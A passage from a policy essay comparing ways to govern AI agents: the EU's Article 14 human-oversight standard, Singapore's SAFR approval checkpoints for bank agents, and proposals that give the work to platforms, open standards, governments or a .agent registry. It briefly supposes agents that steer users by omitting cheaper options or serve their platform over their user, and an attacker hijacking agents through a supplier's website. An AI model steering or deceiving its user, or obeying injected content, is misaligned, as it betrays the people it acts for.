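The standard for Article 14 is much further behind. The Commission originally wanted it by 30 April 2025. In December 2025 it was still part of a combined draft on logging, transparency and oversight. AESIA's *Human oversight guideline* (2025), interim advice to companies from Spain's AI supervisor, cites that draft. JTC 21 has since given human oversight its own draft, prEN 18229-3. Germany's standards body published it on 7 August 2026, more than 15 months after the original deadline for the finished standard, and took comments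 until 7 October. A copy of the draft costs at least €105.20.

If this draft takes as long as EN 18286 did to get from enquiry to citation, the Commission will cite it in late July 2027, about four months before the Annex III duties begin. That is enough time to write documentation but not much time to redesign a product.

If the enquiry on a late AI standard is positive, CEN and CENELEC can skip the final vote and leave the comments for the next version, according to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). This saves time, but a serious flaw that a trade union finds in the human oversight draft might not be fixed until after companies have built to the flawed text.

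The draft covers every sector, so the same text has to work for both loan and exam-marking systems. The table of contents in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) divides oversight measures into three categories: retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. None of these headings mentions approval before an action. An agent that paused and alerted a person would probably fit the second category, but the first suggests that some providers can rely on checking decisions afterwards. The draft also has a section on cases where a person can't technically intervene in real time.

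Whether a later check is enough depends on the action. An employee who reviews yesterday's loan decisions can still reverse a wrongful rejection, but if the agent has sent money to a fraudster, the review may come too late. A requirement for approval before irreversible actions would fit naturally in the draft's section on how quickly people need to react.

The headings on biometric identification are more specific, as the law is. They cover technical means to block identifications that nobody has reviewed, and ways to keep the reviewers independent of each other. Independence makes a large difference to how many false matches get through. Suppose each of two reviewers misses 40% of them. If they judge separately and their errors are unrelated, the pair misses only 16%. If the second reviewer simply agrees with the first, the pair misses 40%, the same as one reviewer alone.

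### Who sits on the committee

CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of JTC 21's members. Corporate Europe Observatory searched online, mainly on LinkedIn, and by January 2025 had found 143 people who said they were involved:

| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

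Microsoft, IBM and Huawei each had four current employees among the members counted, and Amazon had two. The count leaves out members who don't advertise their role, and consultants have more reason to advertise it than civil servants do.

The Commission, which holds no official data on members' affiliations, gives a different picture. It cites a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. The questionnaire was voluntary, and "independent" might include some of the consultants in the other count. The results are on a platform that requires a login, so outsiders can't compare the two counts.

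Headcounts also don't show how the meetings work. A multinational can join the national standards body of each country where it has a branch. One anonymous expert told Corporate Europe Observatory about people from seven countries who seemed to have reached a consensus until "you realise they all have the same line manager". But an association for small businesses leads the working group on risk and quality management, and the trade union confederation leads a task group on inclusiveness. The EU gives the main European consumer group in standardisation an average of €1.37 million a year for all its work, only part of which is on AI.

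### Is this lawmaking by industry?

Critics object that JTC 21 is making political decisions. Experts whose employers may sell loan systems will help decide whether a next-day review is adequate oversight of such a system, a question that affects applicants' rights. Corporate Europe Observatory cites the academics Mélanie Gornet and Winston Maxwell, who observe that the EU had not previously used harmonised standards to show compliance with fundamental rights. Earlier standards dealt with matters engineers can test, such as whether a toy catches fire. Gornet and Maxwell (2024), in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, still see an important role for standards in encouraging good practice. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, suggests that the Commission write its own specifications where the standards leave rights unprotected, and that a new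 benchmarking institute take up questions JTC 21 avoids.

The Commission replies that the work needs people with technical and industry experience, and that companies are the standards' main users. It says the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups would exclude anyone from a company that provides AI systems. It also points to its power to refuse a standard. It has already judged an international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, unsuitable for the Act's rules on quality management, partly because the standard and the Act use "risk" in different senses. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their scope and level of detail. After a standard is cited, member states and the European Parliament can still object to it.

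The European Ombudsman largely accepted this in her decision of 25 November 2026, recorded in *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). Corporate Europe Observatory had complained about the process in July 2025. The Ombudsman found no maladministration and concluded that the Commission's review of standards is meaningful, but she encouraged the Commission to press for more transparency. In an earlier letter, she had noted that the public has no access to JTC 21's agendas and minutes.

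The Commission can reject a standard, but that gives it less control than writing one would. It says it can't interfere with a standard's technical content as long as the text meets the legal requirements. If it rejected the oversight standard in July 2027, companies would face a binding duty that December with no standard to follow. Late standards helped cause the last postponement, so officials would be under heavy pressure to accept a mediocre text. The Commission could issue its own specifications instead. It told the Ombudsman that it wasn't planning to at that stage, but would reconsider if it found the finished standards inadequate.

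### Singapore's checkpoints for bank agents

On 3 July 2026 MAS published a white paper called Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR). According to Fintech News Singapore, it covers agents that act for financial institutions, for example by initiating payments, submitting trading orders or approving credit applications.

SAFR places a checkpoint between every decision an agent makes and its execution, as Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* (2026) explains. One component confirms the agent's identity and what it may do. Another stores the rules that apply to it, an engine checks the proposed action against those rules, and a log records the decision. PYMNTS lists four possible outcomes. With invented limits, a bank that uses an agent to pay its own suppliers might apply them like this:

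| Outcome | Example |
|---|---|
| Execute automatically | S$800 to a regular supplier |
| Execute and flag for review | S$8,000 to a regular supplier, twice the usual bill |
| Pause for a person to approve | S$8,000 to a supplier's new bank account |
| Refuse | Any payment to a company under sanctions |

This is more exact than anything in Article 14, and the third outcome is a true approval gate. SAFR specifies where the gate sits in the process and what it can do, but each bank sets its own limits for which payments need approval.

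SAFR isn't binding. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) notes that SAFR is not regulatory guidance, a statement of what supervisors expect, or a signal of future rules.

MAS's separate guidelines on AI risk management will carry more weight. MAS doesn't treat its guidelines as law, but it considers how well an institution follows them when assessing the institution's risk. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the draft would apply to all financial institutions, and MAS would expect their boards to oversee AI risks. Consultation ended in January 2026, and MAS was still finalising the text in August, when it told parliament that the guidelines cover agents. MAS's chairman, Gan Kim Yong, described the approach as based on principles and SAFR as one potential way to manage agents' actions. The guidelines will therefore look rather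 like Article 14, while SAFR, which is more detailed, will remain optional.

Banks have responded mainly by helping to write the guidance. HSBC, JPMorganChase and OCBC worked on SAFR, alongside Visa, Mastercard, Ant International, Circle and the insurer Manulife. A consortium of financial institutions wrote a risk management toolkit that follows the proposed guidelines and covers agents, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS launches AI risk management toolkit for financial services sector*. The banks' trade association has also published a handbook on generative AI. This suggests that large institutions find the approach acceptable, but it is weak evidence that the checkpoints work. MAS named the eight partners, and none is a consumer group, so industry had at least as much influence on SAFR as on JTC 21's drafts.

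Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority also has a voluntary framework for agents in every sector. It advises organisations to choose checkpoints where an agent needs human approval, particularly before high-stakes or irreversible actions. Version 1.5, from May 2026, extends the guidance to agents in warehouses, delivery networks and public spaces, according to Blockport's *Singapore tightens agentic AI guidance for physical systems*. That month, the opposition politician Sylvia Lim asked the government what would lead it to replace the voluntary code with enforceable standards in high-risk sectors. The ministry's reply, MDDI (2026), describes the framework as guidance for organisations.

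### A broad duty or a detailed one

A broad duty is easy for the government to write, but each company then has to pay for the work of interpreting it. A bank already has lawyers who can decide what "effective" oversight means for its loan agent, while the hotel that ranks job applicants would have to hire a lawyer. The 2026 amendments let small companies use a simplified form for their technical documentation, but designing the oversight still takes as much work.

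Detailed checkpoints give engineers a clearer task, but they can be expensive to run. If an agent proposes 1,000 payments a day and a careful review takes three minutes, reviewing them all takes 50 hours, or about seven employees. If the bank's rules send only 5% to a person, review takes two and a half hours. The cost depends almost entirely on the threshold for review, which SAFR leaves to the bank.

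A broad duty also adapts better to new technology. Article 14 became law before agents could shop, and its wording can still apply to them, whereas the EU's two-factor rule for payments requires an exact amount and fits badly with a limit of "up to $300". Europe loses much of this advantage by relying on harmonised standards, because JTC 21 took more than three years to get from the Commission's request to a public draft on oversight. Singapore can revise SAFR at any time because nobody has to follow it. If MAS made the checkpoints compulsory, banks would have to alter their systems after every change, so revisions would probably become slower and rarer.

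Neither approach prevents consent fatigue. If the bank hired two people instead of seven to review those 1,000 payments, they would have 54 seconds for each one. The log would still show 1,000 human decisions, and the bank would comply with a rule that required only a recorded approval. Article 14 gives a regulator better grounds to object, because it requires that people be able to oversee the system effectively. But without some measure of how well people oversee it, a regulator would have trouble proving that they can't.

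One such measure is to plant known errors among the real cases and count how many the reviewers catch, much as Anthropic did when it showed testers a dangerous command. The European draft has sections on overload and on testing for automation bias. If the final text requires such tests and sets a pass mark, a bank whose reviewers caught five of 100 planted errors could no longer use the standard to show that its oversight was effective.

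## The arguments for each rule-writer, and for dividing the work

The EU left the details of human oversight to a standards committee, and Singapore left the spending limits to each bank. Writers on AI policy disagree about who should make such choices for agents in general.

### Open standards

Yoo, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, describes standards as "enabling infrastructure" for AI. Most AI products combine the work of several companies, such as those that supply data, train the model and adapt it for customers. A standard defines each company's part of the job, what it will receive from the others and how to check their work. Yoo argues that without standards, a single company would have to supply the whole system. The traveller might then have to book through the airline's own agent and pay from the airline's wallet, whereas an open standard would let her switch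 to another agent and keep the same wallet.

Yoo also claims that private standards have generally been better than government ones, citing a 1986 study of broadcasting and a 2001 book on high-technology industries. Both predate the iPhone, so they offer little evidence about markets where one company controls access to most customers.

Yoo's advice on risk is more useful for approval gates. A standard should state how much risk is acceptable and compare it with what would happen without the AI, because even a model that is right 99.999% of the time makes a mistake once in 100,000 tries. Anthropic's automated reviewer let some dangerous commands through, but far fewer than the human testers did. A standard that demanded a perfect gate could rule out the automated reviewer and leave approval to humans, who did worse.

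Even companies that profit from their own platforms endorse shared standards. *Trust Without Trusting* (2026), a proposal for verifying agents' records, notes that in April 2026 Anthropic called for shared infrastructure that no single vendor can provide, and favoured open standards for it.

The best reply is that openness does not disperse control. New America's *AI Agents and Memory* says that MCP makes products compatible but also concentrates control over how agents connect. Wide membership does little to change this. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) reached 305 members in October, but its announcement lists no new Platinum members, who hold every vote on the technical committee.

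Yoo's argument also depends on liability. Yoo reasons that the company selling the final product bears most of the liability, and so has a strong incentive to reject bad components. But an agent's maker can often use its terms of service to make the traveller pay for a mistaken ticket. That incentive is weak until a court or legislature settles who pays. Even Yoo calls the choice between standards bodies and governments a matter of the "comparative second-best".

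### Platforms

Amazon can spot an attack on thousands of its accounts before any regulator hears of it. Platforms can also respond within days, while standards bodies take months. Platforms have reputations to protect as well. In *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?*, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, Chan expects this to make large technology companies take security seriously, and notes that private companies championed the encryption of web traffic.

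Zhang and Xu find that platform control works best when an agent's mistakes would mostly hurt people who never agreed to use it. For example, an agent that reads a group chat can expose messages from everyone in the group, and only the platform can protect them all.

Pattison and colleagues would let platforms restrict agents only to prevent concrete harms, and only by the least restrictive means. Amazon could then suspend an agent that leaked card numbers, but it could not use that leak to justify banning every agent. Many current restrictions are much broader. Rinehart (2026), in *The Coming Fight to Define the Agentic Web*, reports that eBay's user agreement now bans "buy-for-me agents", whatever their safety record.

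Concern for its reputation can also make a platform too cautious. Suppose that for every $500 of fraud agents cause, they save customers $2,000 by finding better prices, for a net gain of $1,500. If the platform refunds the fraud and earns nothing from the savings, it loses $500 by admitting agents. Customers will also complain about the fraud, but if the platform excludes agents, few will know what savings they missed.

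### Agents controlled by their users

In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) focus more on whom an agent serves than on the approval gate. They call an agent that serves the company running it a platform agent, and one that represents only its user an agent advocate. An advocate would run on the user's own device or in an encrypted private cloud.

They expect platform agents to win by default, because the large platforms already have the users, the data and the money. Such an agent would learn a person's habits over years and could then steer her individually, whereas today's recommendation systems rely on statistical patterns across millions of people. She would also find it hard to switch, because a new agent would know nothing about her.

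Approval prompts offer little protection against this kind of steering. The traveller can correctly approve a $280 fare without knowing that her agent left out a $240 one.

Kapoor and colleagues recommend public access to computing power and to capable models that platforms don't own, open standards for interoperability and safety, and market rules that stop platforms from shutting advocates out. They consider open models essential because a small company that builds its agent on a rival's closed model depends on that rival's goodwill. Agents would also carry credentials, and their transactions would pass through clearinghouses that check for fraud and collusion.

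They take several objections seriously. Many people may prefer a platform's agent because it is convenient. Nobody can yet guarantee that an agent is loyal to its user, and a company that starts with loyal agents may later find disloyal ones more profitable. Earlier attempts to decentralise the internet have often failed. They answer that agents can weaken platforms in ways earlier tools couldn't, for example by combining several social media feeds into one. This is more convincing for reading than for buying, since a seller such as an airline still has to accept the purchase.

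They are too confident when they predict in a footnote that the clearinghouses won't become new platforms, since each would do only one job. Card networks do little besides payments, but few shops could manage without them. A clearinghouse becomes a chokepoint if everyone has to use it, however narrow its job. Several competing clearinghouses that had to accept one another's records would be safer.

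### Governments

Only governments can bind unwilling platforms and assign liability by law. Voters can also remove a government that decides badly, which they can't do to Google or the IETF.

*Designing Loyalty*, a brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, proposes using this power to make agent companies fiduciaries, especially where the stakes are high. The duty of loyalty would cover both the company that trained the model and the one that offers the agent, so neither could simply blame the other for a biased recommendation.

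Chan sees a smaller role for government. People will prefer agents they can control, so companies have good reason to build spending limits, previews of an agent's actions and undo functions. They also have reason to let agents identify themselves to websites, because an agent that websites reject isn't much use.

Companies' interests can still diverge from their users' on these features. For example, Chan writes that a vendor could set default spending limits too high or hide the undo function for certain actions. A vendor that earns commission would gain more from a $1,000 default than from a $300 one. Chan compares this with credit cards, where regulation made fraudulent charges easier to dispute.

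Chan finds only one job that clearly requires government, giving companies access to the systems that verify official IDs so that an agent can prove which person or business it represents. Otherwise, Chan argues, governments should start by monitoring. Consumer agencies could test new agents to see whether users can control them and whether the infrastructure treats rival agents fairly. If they found serious problems, governments could convene companies to agree on standards, regulate, or create institutions to supply what was missing.

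Chan thinks the case for government is stronger for risks that affect many companies at once. If several businesses used the same agent to manage inventory, an attacker could hijack it at every one of them through a single supplier's website. Few customers consider that risk when choosing an agent, so companies that sell agents have less reason to prevent it. One safeguard would be a "circuit breaker" that temporarily restricts agents in an emergency. US regulators standardised circuit breakers for stock exchanges after the 1987 crash.

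Chan knew of no interoperability problems and thought it unclear whether infrastructure providers would favour particular agents. The European Commission has since found that several important Android functions were almost exclusively available to Gemini. By Chan's test, this finding is a reason to go beyond monitoring, at least on phones, but the case for regulating undo buttons is still hypothetical.

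Chan also warns that governments may lack the technical skill to build such systems, that people may avoid them for fear of surveillance, and that lobbying could weaken them. Regulators are less accountable to voters than they may seem. Someone who dislikes the FTC's treatment of agents can vote against the president, but she has to use the same vote to express her views on taxes and wars.

### Dividing the work

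Several proposals give the rule-writers different jobs because each lacks something another has. Stanford HAI, for instance, would divide the work among standards bodies, federal regulators and Congress. In a fuller version, the law would set duties and liability, an open body would write the protocol, competing companies would build the approval gates, and independent bodies would certify them.

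For the traveller's flight, the law could require a wallet company to refund any purchase its wallet allowed above a valid limit. A standards body would define the data field that holds the $300 limit. Wallet companies would compete to enforce the limit and write clear prompts, and a certifier would test each wallet by attempting a $340 purchase. If the certifier missed a flaw, the wallet company would still owe the refund, so it would have its own reason to fix the flaw.

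An article in the Harvard JOLT Digest divides the work differently. The user's delegation would determine whom an agent acts for, and the platform's permission would determine where it may act. Agents would have to identify themselves, as Amazon demands. But Amazon would keep its veto if it could withhold permission for any reason. Zhang and Xu's certified delegation would limit that veto, although it wouldn't protect an agent that ignored a revocation or defeated a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out automated visitors.

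Dividing the work can leave gaps between the parts. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) gives the example of AIUC-1, a certification standard for agents that requires companies to "prevent unauthorized AI agent actions" but does not specify how their software should do so. A lenient auditor might accept an instruction telling the model not to make unauthorized payments, where a strict one would insist on code that blocks them. Shared registries and reputation systems are also largely immature and can fail, according to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026).

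Erik P proposes a single rule, "no credential, no action", to close the gap between certification and enforcement in *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities. Before an agent can make a wire transfer, a checkpoint verifies its identity, its permissions and who is responsible for it. The checkpoint also compares the agent's model, tools and settings with those the credential covers, and any change makes the credential invalid. It issues a signed receipt for each action and a receipt with a reason code for each refusal. Erik P expects insurers to spread the system by requiring such records for coverage, as they do in aviation.

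Whoever issued these credentials would have considerable power. If an agent company released a security fix every week and the issuer took three days to approve each one, customers would spend three days of every week using a version with a known flaw or going without the agent. An issuer that owned a competing agent could approve its own fixes the same afternoon.

The submission also discloses the author's patent applications, some of which cover consent management and accountability for autonomous systems. The applications don't make the design worse, but a standards body should obtain a royalty-free licence to every patent needed to implement it before considering it. Otherwise, companies could build the system into their products and later owe royalties.

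### A domain for accountable agents

In *A critical and timely question*, Dyson supports a narrower project, a register of agents under web addresses that end in ".agent". Dyson was the founding chair of ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names, and discloses advising the project. An AI agent can't go to prison, so Dyson wants to link each one to a person or organisation that can be held accountable. A non-profit, the Agent Community Foundation, would set the rules, and only owners who accepted responsibility for their agents could register.

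Dyson would also require liability insurance, because an insurer that pays for an agent's mistakes has good reason to examine the agent first. The cost would burden small companies most. A hypothetical premium of $5,000 a year comes to half a cent per user for an agent with a million users, but $50 per user for an agent with 100.

The foundation applied to ICANN on 12 August 2026. *We Filed the .agent Application. Here Is What It Took* (Nemethi, 2026) reports that the foundation's community has nearly 30,000 members and that the foundation has proposed its main rules as terms of its contract with ICANN. If ICANN agrees, it could enforce the rules, and they would still apply if another company took over the registry. Such a takeover is a real risk. A private-equity firm tried to buy the .org registry, and Dyson joined the campaign that stopped the sale.

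The foundation's rivals for .agent include OpenAI, Meta and Google's Charleston Road Registry, according to CircleID's *OpenAI, Meta and Registry Operators Seek New gTLDs*, which lists 13 applicants. A community applicant can take priority over the others if an independent panel gives it at least 12 of 16 points, according to Agent Community's *One piece of the trusted-agent puzzle*. The applicant's registration policies count for only two of those points, and the rest depend on the community, its endorsements and its connection to the name. A group with excellent rules for agents could therefore lose to one with poor rules.

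If the foundation falls short, the name may go to auction, where OpenAI or Google could easily outbid it. CircleID's *What ICANN’s Contention Sets Reveal About New gTLD Values* notes that ICANN has banned private deals between applicants in this round, so the winning price would be public. Nemethi expects the community evaluation in 2027.

The airline could use a .agent address to find out whom to pursue over a disputed $340 ticket, but not whether the traveller had agreed to the price. The Agent Community itself says that a domain name doesn't make an agent safe. The register would also have little power as long as agents could work without it. If shops started requiring a .agent address, the register's operator could exclude a company from all of them at once, as Visa could with its directory.

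Community control wouldn't fully remove that danger. The application alone costs at least $500,000, so the foundation needs sponsors. Its supporters include Alibaba Cloud and Oracle. Members may also lose interest. Dyson recalls that ICANN's council for the public interest struggled to engage ordinary users, because domain names are a small part of their lives. If only 300 of the 30,000 members voted, a company could win with the votes of 151 employees who had joined for free.

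### Safeguards against capture

Each part of a divided system needs its own protection:

| Part | Who could capture it | What would make that harder |
|---|---|---|
| Legal duties | Companies that lobby for rules only they can afford, or officials who want to punish one company | Deadlines for decisions, written reasons, appeal to a court |
| Protocol | Members with the most votes, staff or patents | Royalty-free licences, a limit on votes per company |
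| Gate | A platform that exempts its own agent | The same checks for every agent, published refusals |
| Certification | A competitor, or the certifier's largest customers | No certifying of rivals, a cap on revenue from any one client |
| Register | An operator that raises prices or removes rivals | Contract terms that bind any later owner, appeal to an outside panel |

Appeals and published refusals work best together. A start-up can't tell from one rejection whether it was unlucky or a victim of bias. If a certifier had to publish its figures on refusals and appeals, and 40 of 50 appeals against it succeeded, the public could see that it was refusing too many agents. The reports could leave out details that would help an attacker.

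Keeping certifiers separate from competitors matters most where a refusal is hard to challenge. On Android, a developer whose assistant Google rejects will have to appeal to someone Google appointed.

Expiry dates can limit a gatekeeper's power as well as an agent's. Under Warner's draft, delay hurts the maker of a blocked agent. If a block lapsed after 14 days unless the platform gave an outside reviewer evidence of a continuing threat, delay would hurt the platform instead. Certificates, however, should stay valid by default if the agent's maker applied for renewal on time, until the certifier decides, except in an emergency. Otherwise, a certifier could remove a competitor from the market by not processing its renewal application.
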